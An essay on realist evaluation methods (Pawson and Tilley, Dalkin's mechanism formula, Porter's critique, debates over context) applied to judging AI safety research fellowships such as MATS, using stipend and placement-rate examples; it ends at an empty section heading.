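# Realist evaluation of research funding: contexts, mechanisms and outcomes in fellowships, grants and alignment agendas

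## What realist evaluation asks of a funded programme

Realist evaluation is a way of studying social programmes, such as job training, crime prevention or health campaigns, by asking what works, for whom, in what circumstances and why. Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, two British social scientists, founded it with *Realistic Evaluation* (1997). The name comes from the philosophical school of realism, which holds that anything with real effects is itself real, including things nobody can see directly, such as social class or a person's reasons. Realists also hold that research can get closer to the truth about these things without reaching certainty. Evaluators have since used the method well beyond crime prevention, where it partly developed. *Realist evaluation*, a guide in BetterEvaluation's online library of evaluation methods, describes the method's use on a £15.7 million British aid programme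 that helped officials in 12 countries to use research evidence.

Research funders also run programmes, including fellowships and grants. A fellowship pays selected people for a fixed period and usually adds supervision, training and contact with other fellows. A grant gives money to a person or an organisation for a proposed piece of work, and the funder mostly leaves them to do it. A research agenda is a line of research that several people or projects pursue towards one stated goal, and a funder can support it through fellowships, grants or both.

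AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and on detecting when they do not. It is part of AI safety, which also covers protection against misuse and the governance of the companies that build the systems.

### A fellowship with a high placement rate

When MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, invited applications for its summer 2026 cohort, it said that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Its fellows spend 12 weeks working with a mentor in Berkeley, in London or remotely. They receive a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and support from a research manager. About three-quarters of them continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. Suppose a funder has the 80% figure and must decide whether to pay for another cohort.

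In an August 2025 comment on the forum post *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Michael Dickens compared the 80% with the 10% of alumni who work on making AI more capable. He thought the ratio looked like "positive ROI", though he added that this was not entirely clear to him. He was replying to a worry that such programmes end up staffing the AI companies. The ratio is relevant to that worry, but it is much weaker evidence that the fellowship caused anyone to choose their career.

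People who apply to an AI safety fellowship are already interested in AI safety, so some might have entered the field without it. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni work in the field. If 75 of them would have found such work without the fellowship, the programme added five people. If only 20 would have, it added 60. The reported percentage is the same in both cases, but the funder would presumably decide differently. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of more than 600 alumni of such programmes, listed the share who would have entered the field anyway as an open question. Asking alumni helps only a little. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, cautions that the credit alumni give the programme should be treated as their subjective view, not as a controlled estimate.

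Even a funder who knew how many researchers MATS had added to the field would not know which parts of the programme were responsible. MATS supplies money, computing power, a mentor, a peer group and a place to live all at once, and the placement rate does not separate their effects. The mentor's name on a reference letter might account for nearly all of the effect, in which case the funder could pay for more mentors and drop the housing. Or the stipend might matter most, because it lets people leave a job they could not otherwise afford to leave.

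A funder might want to repeat a fellowship in a city with no AI safety organisations, or offer it to economists instead of programmers. Westhorp (2014) explains in *Realist Impact Evaluation*, an introduction for people who commission evaluations, that if evaluators collect data only on outcomes, programme staff will not know how to reproduce those outcomes in another setting, because they do not know what caused them.

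### What Pawson and Tilley objected to

The standard way to address the worry that people would have come anyway is to use a comparison group of similar people or projects without the funding. Their results serve as an estimate of what would have happened to the funded group without the programme. Ideally, the evaluator assigns people to the two groups at random. If the funded group does better on average, the evaluator credits the programme with the difference.

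Pawson and Tilley thought that evaluators who stopped there had missed most of what mattered. According to *Realist Evaluation*, a briefing from TASO, a British centre for evidence on access to higher education, they held that this design reduces a programme to a set of variables and, by controlling for differences, strips out the context in which the programme operates. In a 1994 article that preceded the book, they also rejected the design's assumption that a programme is an outside force to which subjects simply respond. They argued that people make programmes work by choosing to use what is on offer, and can do so only if their circumstances let them.

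*Realist Evaluation* (Pawson and Tilley, 2004), a later paper that the British Cabinet Office funded, illustrates the point with two ways of preventing tooth decay. Fluoride in the water supply protects anyone who swallows the water, whatever they think of it. A campaign to make people brush twice a day works only if they notice the message, believe it and act on it, and some will find it boring or patronising. Drug trials use placebos and blinding to keep human intentions out of the result, but a brushing campaign works through those intentions. A research fellowship is closer to the brushing campaign.

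A realist evaluator asks "What works for whom in what circumstances and in what respects, and how?" instead of "does this programme work?" Evaluators can't answer that from an average, as one of the paper's examples shows. Duguid evaluated a higher-education course in Canadian prisons. One group of the men he studied had serious convictions, broken homes and unfinished schooling. For each age band, he compared the share of men who stayed out of prison with the share forecast by a standard statistical predictor.

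| Age on admission | Predicted rehabilitation rate (%) | Actual rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 43 | 69 |
| 22–25 | 43 | 41 |
| 26–30 | 40 | 41 |
| 31–35 | 40 | 57 |
| 36 and over | 47 | 89 |

The predictor already allows for age, so the differences do not just reflect the tendency of older men to give up crime. The course seems to have helped the youngest and oldest men a great deal and men in their twenties hardly at all. The simple average of the five gains, about 17 points, fits the men aged 31 to 35, but it is far below the 42-point gain of the oldest men and well above the negligible gain of men in their twenties. Duguid suggested that the course sheltered the youngest men from the culture of the prison wings, that it came to the older men as a last chance, and that men in their twenties had too much invested in their standing as criminals to care. Pawson and Tilley treat these explanations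 as hypotheses that Duguid went on to test with further comparisons and interviews.

Duguid's table depends on its column of predicted rates, which estimates what would have happened without the course. If Duguid had reported only the right-hand column, the 57% for men aged 31 to 35 would have been as uninformative to readers as the 80% from MATS is to a funder. The realist analysis adds to an estimate of this kind and may not work without one.

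Realist evaluators often work without a comparison group, and BetterEvaluation states that a realist design does not need to construct one. Instead, they mainly compare subgroups within the same programme. Such comparisons can show that fellows with a certain kind of mentor did better than the rest, but they cannot by themselves show how many in either group would have ended up in the field without the fellowship.

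### Regular differences and the process behind them

The dispute about method reflects an underlying dispute about causes. Befani (2012) sets out the main positions fairly in *Models of Causality and Causal Inference*, a review for a British government study of how to evaluate aid.

One old way to identify causes is to look for regularity. If one event always accompanies another, across many cases that differ in everything else, the evaluator infers that they are causally connected. A stricter version compares two cases that are identical except that the supposed cause is present in only one; randomised trials are the best-known application. Pawson and Tilley call this reasoning successionist, because the evaluator infers causes from one thing following another. Its weakness is that the evaluator observes the programme and the result but learns nothing about what happened in between.

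The alternative is generative causation, in which an evaluator explains a result by describing the process that produced it. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Rom Harré, the subject of an early chapter in Pawson's later book *How to Think Like a Realist*.

Befani illustrates the difference with a story philosophers have long used. A man with two enemies sets out across a desert. One enemy makes a hole in his water bottle. The other, who does not know about the hole, poisons the water. The water drains away before the poison can harm him, and the man dies of thirst. To find out whether the hole killed him, an investigator compares him with an identical man whose bottle had the poison but no hole. That man dies too, so the investigator wrongly concludes that the hole had no effect. An autopsy would settle the question, because the doctor would trace how this particular man died.

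Some applicants rejected by a programme reach the same result by another route. For example, one might join a rival fellowship and get the same sort of job six months later. Befani points out that comparing accepted and rejected applicants may then show no net effect, even though the programme did produce the result for the people it accepted.

Whether that makes the comparison misleading depends on what the funder wants to know. If the funder wants to know whether one more cohort, in this city and this year, will add researchers to the field, "no difference" is the correct answer, even though the fellowship can produce researchers elsewhere. If the funder is deciding whether to start a fellowship in a country that has none, the same answer could be badly misleading. Befani makes a similar distinction between uses of evaluation. A simple link between programme and result may be enough to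 justify spending, but improving a programme or extending it to other places requires knowing how its parts work.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, whom Befani cites, makes the related point that an experiment establishes that something works "here", but inferring that it will work "somewhere else" takes further knowledge. Realists try to supply that knowledge, though with less precision. As TASO explains, people's choices follow patterns but are not fully predictable, so realists do not estimate the probability that a programme will lead to a result. Instead, they offer a plausible explanation of where it is more likely to succeed.

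Plausible explanations are easy to produce and can be false. Pawson and Tilley accept that there will always be rival explanations and advise evaluators to eliminate as many as they can. Befani thinks describing a mechanism is, in theory, the most refined way to understand a cause, but hard to do in complex systems, where a rough correlation may be the first sign of a mechanism. She advises evaluators, where possible, to look for evidence that cause and effect occur together, analyse which other conditions the effect needs, and explain how the cause produces the effect. This seems right, and it is less exclusive than the position Pawson and Tilley started from.

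### Starting from a programme theory

Realist evaluators begin with the programme theory, the account of how a programme's activities are supposed to lead to its results. Every programme has one, even if nobody has written it down. Pawson and Tilley give the example of health educators who blamed teenagers' unhealthy habits on the influence of film, soap and rock stars. The educators tried to counter this by filling teenage magazines with equally attractive but healthier figures, above all the footballer David Beckham. The evidence was that girls enjoyed the pictures but took no more exercise. An evaluator can say where this theory failed, because the magazines won the girls' attention but admiring an athlete did not lead them to behave like one.

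A first version of the fellowship's theory might be that able people stay out of AI safety because they lack a supervisor, a track record and the savings to retrain. On this theory, the fellowship gives them a mentor and an income, they produce a piece of research, an employer sees it, and they get a job that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone weaker. MATS similarly describes its purpose as solving a "talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research. The theory would fail for someone who already had a supervisor and savings, or if employers had plenty of good candidates and too few posts. A high placement rate would not reveal either failure.

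Realist evaluation differs from other kinds of programme theory in requiring the evaluator to name a mechanism and a context. The mechanism is roughly what the programme offers together with how people respond to it, and the context is the conditions that determine whether they respond that way, though writers on the method disagree about exactly how to define both terms. The evaluator then looks for the outcomes that should follow if the theory is right.

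A funder should know in advance what kind of answer to expect from a realist evaluation. Pawson and Tilley imagine a policy-maker who asks "Should we fund X rather than Y?" and reply that one should first check whether the two are commensurable. Asked for results before the next spending round, they answer "Sorry, not in all honesty". They say they do better with questions such as whether a programme would work in a given place, whom it should target and how it should adapt over time.

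The British government's *Supplementary Guide* on realist evaluation, updated in July 2025, recommends the method for pilots, programmes with mixed results and programmes about to spread to new settings. The guide advises against using it when the commissioner needs only the average net effect, or when there are no outcome data.

A realist approach suits alignment funding in some ways, because the programmes are young, their results probably vary a lot from person to person, and funders keep extending them to new places and new kinds of applicant. But a funder choosing between another cohort and a set of grants also needs an estimate of net effect. Alumni records can't show whether the funding reduced harms from powerful AI, which is the result alignment funders ultimately care about, so an evaluator has to rely on more immediate results such as jobs, papers and new organisations. It may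 still be possible to judge alignment funding by naming the mechanisms it triggers and the contexts they need, but that depends first on how precisely an evaluator can say what a mechanism is.

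## Mechanisms: what a programme offers and how people respond

Pawson and Tilley define a programme's mechanism as the resources it offers combined with the reasoning of the people who respond to them. The resources can be money, information, training or someone's time. Van Belle and colleagues (2016), in *Can “realist” randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?*, include in reasoning people's values, beliefs and attitudes as well as the logic they apply to a situation.

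*What's in a mechanism?* (Dalkin, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2015) uses security cameras as an example. Cameras lower crime only if they make potential offenders think they are more likely to get caught. The cameras are the resource, and the offenders' new view of the risk is the response. If no offender notices the cameras, the programme has supplied a resource without triggering a mechanism.

### Separating the resource from the response

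Dalkin and colleagues wanted a clearer way to tell mechanisms from contexts because they had struggled to do so while evaluating an end-of-life care programme in 14 general practices in one part of the UK. The practices kept registers of patients approaching the end of life, so that staff could plan care with them. Staff registered fewer patients with other illnesses than with cancer, particularly in care homes. The researchers knew this outcome but could not decide whether the context was the unpredictable course of illnesses other than cancer, care homes in general, or the difficulty of using the register for patients with those illnesses.

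They settled the question by writing down the resource and the response separately. The register was the resource. The context was that staff had to use it with older patients whose illnesses took an unpredictable course. Staff responded with anxiety about registering people who might decline and then improve again, and so they registered fewer of them. Dalkin and colleagues put this into a general formula:

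M (resources) + C → M (reasoning) = O

In Dalkin and colleagues' formula, M stands for mechanism, C for context and O for outcome, and the signs are shorthand, not arithmetic. It means that a programme introduces resources into existing circumstances, people's reasoning changes as a result, and what they then do leads to the outcome. Dalkin and colleagues present it as an extension of Pawson and Tilley's original formula, context + mechanism = outcome. The extended version has the advantage that an evaluator must specify both the resource and the change in reasoning.

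They also argued that a mechanism can operate to different degrees, rather than being either on or off. Pawson and Tilley had compared mechanisms to gunpowder, which explodes when lit, but only if it is dry, compact and supplied with oxygen. Dalkin and colleagues thought a dimmer switch was a better comparison for programmes that depend on people's choices. In their study, staff became more anxious as patients' illnesses progressed, and those with more experience of these illnesses were less anxious. Research fellows' confidence presumably varies in the same way. An evaluator who records only whether fellows "gained confidence" will miss the difference between someone who sends one job application and someone who resigns to look for research work full time.

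### Activities, intermediate results and statistical mediators

Programme staff often describe a mechanism by naming an activity, such as workshops. The evaluator Carol Weiss, quoted by Dalkin and colleagues, wrote that the mechanism is "not the program service per se but the response that the activities generate". The same workshop might teach a fellow a technique, introduce her to a future co-author or convince her that she dislikes research. An evaluator who lists "workshops" as the mechanism can check only that they took place, not which of these responses they produced. *The concept of mechanism from a realist approach* (Lacouture, Breton and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 49 documents on realist evaluation in public health and found that a few treated the programme's activities or strategies as its mechanisms.

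"Skills rose" is an early outcome, not a mechanism, and it leaves open why skills rose and why better skills would lead to a job. Realists themselves have blurred this distinction. Pawson, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2005) discuss a training programme meant to reduce unemployment, and illustrate the search for its mechanism by asking whether "skills and motivation" have changed. Motivation is at least part of how people reason, but a change in skill becomes part of a mechanism only when someone acts on it, for example when a trainee finds that she can do the work and applies for posts she would previously have ignored.

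A statistical mediator is harder to tell apart from a mechanism. It is a variable, measured between the programme and the outcome, that accounts for some of the programme's effect. Suppose a stipend raises the time people spend on research by 15 hours a week, and each extra weekly hour raises their chance of a research job by 2 percentage points. If nothing else drives both hours and jobs, the stipend's effect through research time is 15 × 2 = 30 percentage points. But fellows might work the extra hours because they gave up their paid jobs, or because they felt trusted and wanted to justify the trust. Cutting the stipend would undo the extra hours in the first case but might not in the second.

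Lacouture and colleagues report that Pawson and Tilley saw a mechanism as a theory about what people could do with their resources and reasoning, not strictly as a variable. Some evaluators use the word in the statistical sense. In 2005, for example, Huey-Tsyh Chen called a programme component that comes between two others a "mediating" mechanism. An evaluator can use both ideas together, because a measured mediator is evidence for some mechanisms and against others.

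### One stipend, several mechanisms

Realist evaluators usually begin with several possible mechanisms for the same resource. The British government's *Supplementary Guide* describes a scheme in which householders marked their property to prevent burglary. Marking might make stolen goods harder to sell, make thieves easier to convict, help return goods to their owners, or deter burglars who expected trouble. The researcher tested these possibilities in three isolated villages, where a police officer visited every house and the scheme was heavily publicised. Burglaries fell significantly, and the evidence tended to favour deterrence. She suggested that burglars might have been reacting to the window stickers advertising the scheme rather than to the marks. If so, a police force could probably keep the stickers and save most of the cost of marking.

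The same analysis applies to a stipend. The MATS fellowship, for example, pays $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week. The payment could help produce researchers in at least three ways.

A fellowship could free time for fellows who would otherwise do research in the evenings after a paid job, because the stipend lets them leave the job and do research all day. It could also show a fellow that someone competent believes in her, so that she takes her own prospects more seriously. Or it could make a risky career move affordable. A programmer with a mortgage might want to try alignment research but be unable to go three months without pay, particularly for something that might not work out.

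The three mechanisms lead to different predictions about what would happen if the funder changed the stipend. The predictions in this table are hypothetical.

| Mechanism | Funder halves the stipend | Funder pays nothing but selects as strictly as before | Funder keeps the stipend but draws names from a hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frees time | Fellows without other income take paid work on the side and do less research | Research hours fall further | No change |
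| Shows belief in the person | Little change | Some loss, if fellows take payment as a stronger sign than praise | Confidence gains shrink, although fellows receive the same money |
| Makes a risky move affordable | Applicants with debts or dependants decline; those with savings still come | Almost everyone who comes has savings or other support | No change in who can afford to come |

A stipend can free time or make a move affordable, and the two are easy to confuse because both depend on replacing lost earnings. If the stipend mainly frees time, fellows will work fewer hours after a cut. If it mainly makes the move affordable, more people will turn down a place or never apply. These people never become alumni, so the fellowship could halve its stipend, lose many of the people it would have helped most, and still report that 80% of its alumni work in the field.

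Alternatively, the stipend may have no effect, because the fellows would have come and worked just as hard without it. Halving it would then change very little, but the belief mechanism predicts the same result, so this test could not tell a funder which explanation was right. The funder would learn more by comparing fellows who had doubted their ability before they were accepted with fellows who had already won plenty of recognition. If the award works by showing belief, it should change the first group's plans more.

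The effect of a stipend cut also depends on its size. Research hours would probably fall gradually as the stipend fell. Resigning from a job is a yes-or-no decision, so each applicant has a minimum stipend she will accept. If these minimums vary widely, acceptances will also fall gradually. But if most applicants pay similar rents in the same city, acceptances could drop suddenly once the stipend no longer covers the rent.

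The best use of a funder's money also depends on which mechanism is at work. If fellows mainly needed someone to believe in them, a detailed letter from a respected researcher might help them nearly as much as the stipend. If they mainly needed protection against failure, a promise of several months' pay after the fellowship could be worth more to them than a higher weekly rate. Most MATS fellows go on to a funded extension, which may already provide some of that protection, but it would reassure applicants only if they expected to get it.

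Evaluators can ask fellows which mechanisms affected them, but the answers may be unreliable. *Keeping it real* (Punton and Vogel, 2020) describes the difficulties of evaluating the British aid programme on the use of research evidence, for which the team interviewed 567 people over three years. The team recognised that some people might say what they thought the evaluators wanted to hear, in the hope of more funding, and that often only a few people could be expected to know why a particular change had happened. They therefore asked for concrete examples and compared the accounts of participants, managers and programme staff. A fellow who hopes for an extension has a reason to call the stipend essential, so it would probably be more informative to ask what she had arranged to do that summer before the offer came.

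The first list of mechanisms is also likely to be incomplete. In the first round of their evaluation, Punton and Vogel thought that change came from committed senior officials who pushed for it. In the second round, they found that some projects were creating their own supporters. Project staff had worked with officials to build a practical tool, and when it proved useful, people in the organisation became enthusiastic and promoted the use of evidence themselves. A programme based on the first mechanism would recruit powerful people, while one based on the second would build something useful with ordinary staff.

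### When somebody else does the responding

A fellowship that teaches nothing might still have an excellent placement rate if it tested several hundred applicants, accepted 30 and published their names, and AI safety organisations hired from the list. It may seem to have no mechanism, because the fellows think and act as they did before.

The people who respond to a programme may not be the people it is meant to help. In the study of end-of-life care, the staff's anxiety explained which patients were on the register, and the patients' own reasoning played no part. In the screening fellowship, the resource is a credible judgement about each applicant, and employers respond to it. An employer might reason that the selectors have examined an applicant for longer than it could, and so offer her an interview.

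An evaluator could test this account. If it is right, employers should rely on the list most when they find applicants hard to judge, for instance because the organisation is small or the applicant has an unusual background. Someone with a doctorate and well-known papers should gain little from being on it. Adding or removing training should not affect placements, but placements should suffer if the fellowship lowered its standards and employers noticed. Some rejected applicants may also take the rejection as a verdict on their ability and leave the field, an unintended result that alumni records would not show.

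Even if employers use the list of fellows to decide whom to hire, the fellowship may add nobody to the field. If employers have ten posts and would have filled all ten anyway, the list changes who gets the jobs but not how many people do the research. It adds researchers only if employers would otherwise have left posts empty because they did not trust the candidates. If employers never look at the list, the fellowship has no mechanism for placing people and has only identified applicants who were going to be hired anyway. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator would have to find out what employers knew and what they would have done without the list.

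Realists disagree more about whether an institution can have a mechanism of its own. Pawson and Tilley look for mechanisms in human reasoning. The philosopher Roy Bhaskar, whose critical realism influenced them, located mechanisms mainly in social structures, such as the power and resources of large institutions. Dalkin and colleagues think the right level depends on what one wants to explain. Someone explaining a large social transformation will look for structural mechanisms. Someone asking whether a fitness programme makes its participants healthier can concentrate on how they respond, and a fellowship for a few dozen people is closer to this second case.

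Punton and Vogel needed a wider definition of mechanisms for their aid programme, because it worked with individual officials, their organisations' procedures and national networks. They included both people's choices and the powers that people or institutions have because of their position in society. Even so, they found it considerably easier to take account of individual and organisational conditions than of power and politics. The *Supplementary Guide* describes a simpler case, a government scheme that offered firms a low-risk way into the electricity market. Its evaluators treated the firms as the ones who recognised the low risk and decided to take part.

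Speaking of an organisation's response is convenient shorthand, but it can mislead when the people involved in the decision would have reasoned differently from one another. If a university accepts a grant for a post in alignment research, the head of department may want the overhead payment, one professor may care about the topic, and the hiring committee may think it too speculative. An evaluator who writes that "the university responded" has not found out which of them the grant persuaded.

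Some effects do not depend on which people are involved. If a university does not let staff on short contracts supervise doctoral students, a new short-contract post will produce no doctoral students, whoever works in the department. So institutions have causal powers of their own. If the result would be the same with different people in the same jobs, the explanation lies at least partly in the institution's rules, although realists disagree about whether to call such rules a mechanism or part of the context.

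### The objection that evaluators use the word inconsistently

Marchal, Van Belle and colleagues (2012), in *Is realist evaluation keeping its promise?*, reviewed the use of realist evaluation in health systems research. They found that researchers disagreed about what a mechanism is and how it differs from an essential context condition. Researchers also often used "realist evaluation", "theory of change" and "theory-driven evaluation" interchangeably. A sceptic could conclude that realist evaluators are free to call anything that accompanied a success its mechanism.

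Later reviews add to the sceptic's case. Lacouture and colleagues looked for the features that Pawson and his co-authors had attributed to mechanisms, and found none that appeared in all 49 documents. In *What is this thing called a mechanism?*, Lemire, Kwako and colleagues (2020) still described systematic knowledge of how evaluators define and use the term as limited. Accounts differ even on the standard gunpowder example. According to Dalkin and colleagues, Pawson and Tilley's mechanism is the chemical composition of the powder, but the *Supplementary Guide* calls the spark the mechanism. Punton and Vogel list the "buy-in" of senior staff as an outcome in their first round and as part of a mechanism in their second. The evaluators of DELTAS Africa, a research-training programme, also had to reclassify "buy-in".

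Dalkin and colleagues offer their formula partly as a remedy, since having to write down the response as well makes it harder to mistake an activity for a mechanism. They report that beginners at a realist summer school found it useful. This is weak evidence, because it comes from the people who proposed the formula and does not show that the beginners reached better conclusions. Westhorp, in work that Punton and Vogel cite, takes a different approach. She holds that mechanisms are constructs that can be framed in many ways, and that evaluators should choose a framing useful for the situation. That is sensible, but it gives evaluators some freedom to choose the framing that makes the programme look good.

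A better safeguard is to require every proposed mechanism to predict something that a rival does not. People may disagree about whether to call the spark or the powder the mechanism, but this does no harm because they all expect damp powder not to explode. "Workshops" fails the requirement because it predicts nothing in particular. The three accounts of the stipend meet it, at least when compared with each other.

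The problem Marchal and colleagues found is more serious when someone tries to combine studies. A reviewer who counted how many fellowships "worked through mentoring" might be counting an activity in one evaluation and a response in the next. The problem seems manageable within a single evaluation, provided the evaluators state which resource and whose response they mean.

### Porter's objection and his alternative formula

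Sam Porter, a nursing scholar who has carried out realist evaluations, thinks the fault lies in the concept of mechanism and not just in how people use it. His main complaint in *The uncritical realism of realist evaluation* (2015) is that Pawson and Tilley use one word for both people's choices and social structure, meaning the lasting distribution of wealth, jobs and authority that limits those choices. He thinks this leaves too little room for choice. He also wants evaluators to analyse structure separately, and he places social mechanisms within it. He allows that context + mechanism = outcome may be adequate for the natural world, but people can think about what a programme offers them and decide what to do.

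Porter therefore reserves "mechanism" for what lies outside the person and gives agency, the capacity to choose, a term of its own:

CM + PM + A = O

CM stands for contextual mechanisms, the forces already at work before the programme starts. PM stands for programme mechanisms, which the designers add, and A stands for agency. *The possibility of critical realist randomised controlled trials* (Porter, McConnell and Reid, 2017) illustrates the distinction with an evaluation of the Liverpool Care Pathway for the Dying Patient. Withdrawing resources for staff training made the pathway less effective, but nurses tended to keep promoting it through informal teaching, while physicians were less committed to keeping it going.

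In *Evaluating realist evaluation* (2017), Porter reports that Pawson called the new formula potentially valuable but had reservations. Pawson thought that his own model already gave contexts causal powers, that formulas encourage mechanical thinking, and that evaluators need imagination to deal with each situation. Porter agrees about the danger of formulas, but answers that Pawson and Tilley give contexts causal powers in some places and treat them as passive circumstances in others. He wanted to remove this ambiguity.

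The two formulas label the same facts about the stipend differently, but every prediction in the table stays the same. For Porter, the $15,000 is the programme mechanism, the applicant's rent and savings are among the contextual mechanisms, and her decision to resign from her job is agency. For Dalkin and colleagues, the $15,000 is the resource half of the mechanism, the rent and savings are context, and her thinking about whether to resign is the reasoning half.

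The formulas do point to different views of randomised trials. Porter, McConnell and Reid think that a trial can isolate the effect of one mechanism, because they define mechanisms as external to the participants. Van Belle and colleagues deny that an evaluator can divide mechanisms into separate, measurable units. The difference matters little in practice for the stipend, because under either definition a funder could pay randomly chosen fellows different amounts but would still have to investigate the fellows' reasons to learn why the amount mattered.

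Porter's wider position could change how evaluators judge a fellowship, even if it didn't change how they explain its results. He wants evaluators to ask whether participants experience a programme as meeting their needs or as alienating, and to praise or condemn it accordingly. Pawson wants evaluators to explain people's choices without condemning them. If a stipend persuaded many people to leave secure jobs for a field with few posts, Porter could count their experience against the fellowship even if the funder was pleased with the researchers it gained.

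His formula might also lead an evaluator to treat savings as the product of a contextual mechanism, and so to ask why some applicants have them and others do not. An evaluator who files savings under "context" may simply record that the stipend matters more to people without them. If savings come mostly from family wealth, cutting the stipend would select fellows by how rich their parents are, and the funder might do better to pay more to applicants with debts or dependants than to pay everyone the same. A careful evaluator could reach this conclusion with either formula, but only by looking closely at the circumstances in which people receive the offer.

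## Contexts: for whom and in what circumstances

In realist evaluation, a context is any condition that a mechanism needs or that stops it from operating. *What is Realist Evaluation* (Manzano, 2023), a set of teaching slides, similarly defines contexts as the existing features of a place or situation that are relevant to the programme's mechanisms. If a stipend works by making a career change affordable, an applicant's lack of savings is part of its context. Her home town probably isn't, because it is hard to think of a mechanism that depends on it.

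### Participants as part of the context

In realist evaluation, "context" includes the participants themselves as well as their surroundings, such as a city or an institution. The participants are the "for whom" in the realist question. Manzano asks her students to analyse the saying that the same boiling water softens the potato and hardens the egg, and in her answer the context is the potato or the egg.

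BetterEvaluation's guide gives the example of a parenting course that has different results for mothers and fathers, perhaps because of social norms about who looks after children. Parents' free time, beliefs about parenting or mental health may also affect whether they use what they learn. "Fathers" is therefore shorthand for several conditions that often go together. An evaluator who finds that the course works for mothers but not for fathers has a useful pattern, but can't yet say whether it would work for a father raising his children alone.

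Context can also determine which mechanism operates. Wong, Westhorp and colleagues (2017), in *Quality and reporting standards, resources, training materials and information for realist evaluation*, describe a school meals programme in two places. In a poor rural area after a famine, the meals may work by relieving young children's hunger. Among disaffected teenagers in a troubled inner city, they may work mainly by making pupils feel valued. Cheaper but equally nourishing food would presumably do little harm in the rural school, while rude canteen staff could ruin the programme in the city. Similarly, a stipend could free one fellow's time and reassure another who doubts her ability.

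### Telling a context from background

Reports on fellowships often give the city, the dates, and the fellows' ages and degrees, most of which is background. Greenhalgh and Manzano (2021), in *Understanding 'context' in realist evaluation and synthesis*, argue that a setting is not in itself a context, although features of how it operates can be. If a health programme works in some prisons but not in others, the prison setting alone can't explain the difference. The evaluator has to find out which features of the prisons help or hinder the programme.

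An evaluator can test a proposed context by naming the mechanism that would fail without it. "The fellowship takes place in London" is too general to pass. If the context is instead that researchers from nearby employers come to lunch and get to know the fellows before those employers advertise a post, it passes, because fellows who never met an employer would lose this route to a job. The specific version is also more useful to the funder, since a remote fellowship might do equally well if it introduced fellows to employers in some other way.

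A study of hospital management in Ghana, summarised in BetterEvaluation's guide, shows how the test can change the interpretation of a result. Staff who felt that managers supported them made extra effort, such as working late. The guide lists as context that managers had little freedom over recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal. Since staff made the effort anyway, the mechanism does not seem to need managers to have those powers. This limit on managers doesn't explain why staff responded, but it is worth reporting because a reader might assume that managers can't win extra effort without control over pay.

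A clever evaluator can invent a mechanism for almost any condition, which weakens the test. The mechanism should therefore imply a difference that someone could look for. If the lunches matter, fellows who attended them should get more offers from those employers than equally able fellows who worked remotely.

Evaluators who sort conditions into types still have to do this work. Pawson's later writing divides context into four layers: individuals, relationships between people, institutions and the wider social and economic setting. Shaw, Steele Gray and colleagues (2018) tried to apply realist ideas to community-based health care in Canada and New Zealand, and concluded in *Mechanisms, contexts and points of contention* that such layers do little to help a research team determine which contexts matter. They prefer to start with the outcomes that stand out in the data and trace back to their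 possible causes. *Categories of context in realist evaluation*, a study of patient-safety programmes in England, instead sorts contexts by how they affect a mechanism, for example through resources or motivation. That seems more useful, because the evaluator must have a mechanism in mind before choosing a category.

### Fixed features and changing relations

Realists have written much less about contexts than about mechanisms. In their comprehensive review, *Unpacking Context in Realist Evaluations*, Lemire, Bohni-Nielsen and Tangsig (2021) wrote that systematic knowledge of how evaluators understand and apply context was limited, despite the concept's central role.

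Greenhalgh and Manzano examined how researchers use the term "context". They searched for studies published in 2018 whose titles or abstracts described them as realist, and found 141. Of these, 84 mentioned context in the title or abstract and stated that they used realist methods. They read 40 of the 84 in full: 14 evaluations, 19 literature reviews and 7 protocols (published study plans). Only 18 of the 40 (45%) defined context. They chose the 40 to cover a range of designs, not to produce a precise count, so 45% is not a reliable estimate for all realist research. It is still surprising that 22 studies did not define a term their explanations depended on.

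Researchers have treated context in two broad ways. Some saw it as a set of observable features, already in place when the programme starts, that trigger or block a mechanism. Others saw it as relationships and rules that shape people's responses and change while the programme runs.

A review of HIV testing in low- and middle-income countries, which took the feature view, noted that laws against homosexuality and policies of mandatory reporting for positive results reduced testing in some African countries. Greenhalgh and Manzano objected that this treated the laws as a single barrier and did not explain how they interact with the reporting policies. Presumably a man who has sex with men has more to fear from a reported result if it might lead to his prosecution. If so, repealing the law would also reduce the harm done by the reporting policy, an effect that a list of separate barriers would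 not show.

They preferred an evaluation of a programme that helped young people with life-limiting conditions move from children's to adult health services. The evaluation identified staff time as context and explained why it mattered. Staff who had time could organise care around the young person, who then felt some ownership of the move and kept attending the clinic. Extra hours spent on paperwork would presumably have achieved nothing. A funder who counts the hours of supervision that each research fellow receives could make the mistake of assuming that the hours are enough, when a weekly hour does little for a fellow who is afraid to admit that she is stuck.

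A programme can also change the conditions in which it operates. Greenhalgh and Manzano cite a study of British referral management centres, which handle family doctors' referrals of patients to specialists. Some centres began by collecting data on the number of referrals. Health commissioners used the data to set up new services, and the centres then had to start assessing patients to direct each one to the right service. Conditions can also make a programme less effective over time. Most weight-loss programmes fail in the long run, which Greenhalgh and Manzano attribute to holidays, social engagements and other events that gradually reduce the dieter's motivation.

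*Reconsidering context* (Coldwell, 2019) makes a similar argument about training for schoolteachers. Evaluators often list senior leaders' support as a contextual factor, and Coldwell argues that they should consider features such as the history of that support and its capacity to change. A head teacher might approve a course in September and lose interest by March, after an inspector has criticised something else. An evaluator who recorded her support only at the start would struggle to explain the results.

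If contexts are fixed features, a funder should identify the best conditions and reproduce them, but if they are changing relations, there is no ideal set of conditions to reproduce, and the funder should match the programme to each place and keep adapting it. Greenhalgh and Manzano favour the relational view, and *Protocol for a realist evaluation of a COPD clinical pathway in Saskatchewan*, which concerns care for chronic lung disease, adopts their definition.

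Greenhalgh and Manzano's relational view of context gives a convincing account of what makes a good explanation. But a funder has to choose a site before fellows and supervisors have any relationships to study, so it must rely on observable features, such as how many experienced supervisors work there. The relational view also gives little guidance on when to stop looking for relevant context. Pawson told Greenhalgh and Manzano that context can mean "absolutelybloodyeverything". Even Manzano's later teaching slides describe contexts as pre-existing features. A sensible compromise is to choose sites using a short list of observable features, then check during the programme whether each has the effect the funder expected.

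### Conditions that nobody writes down

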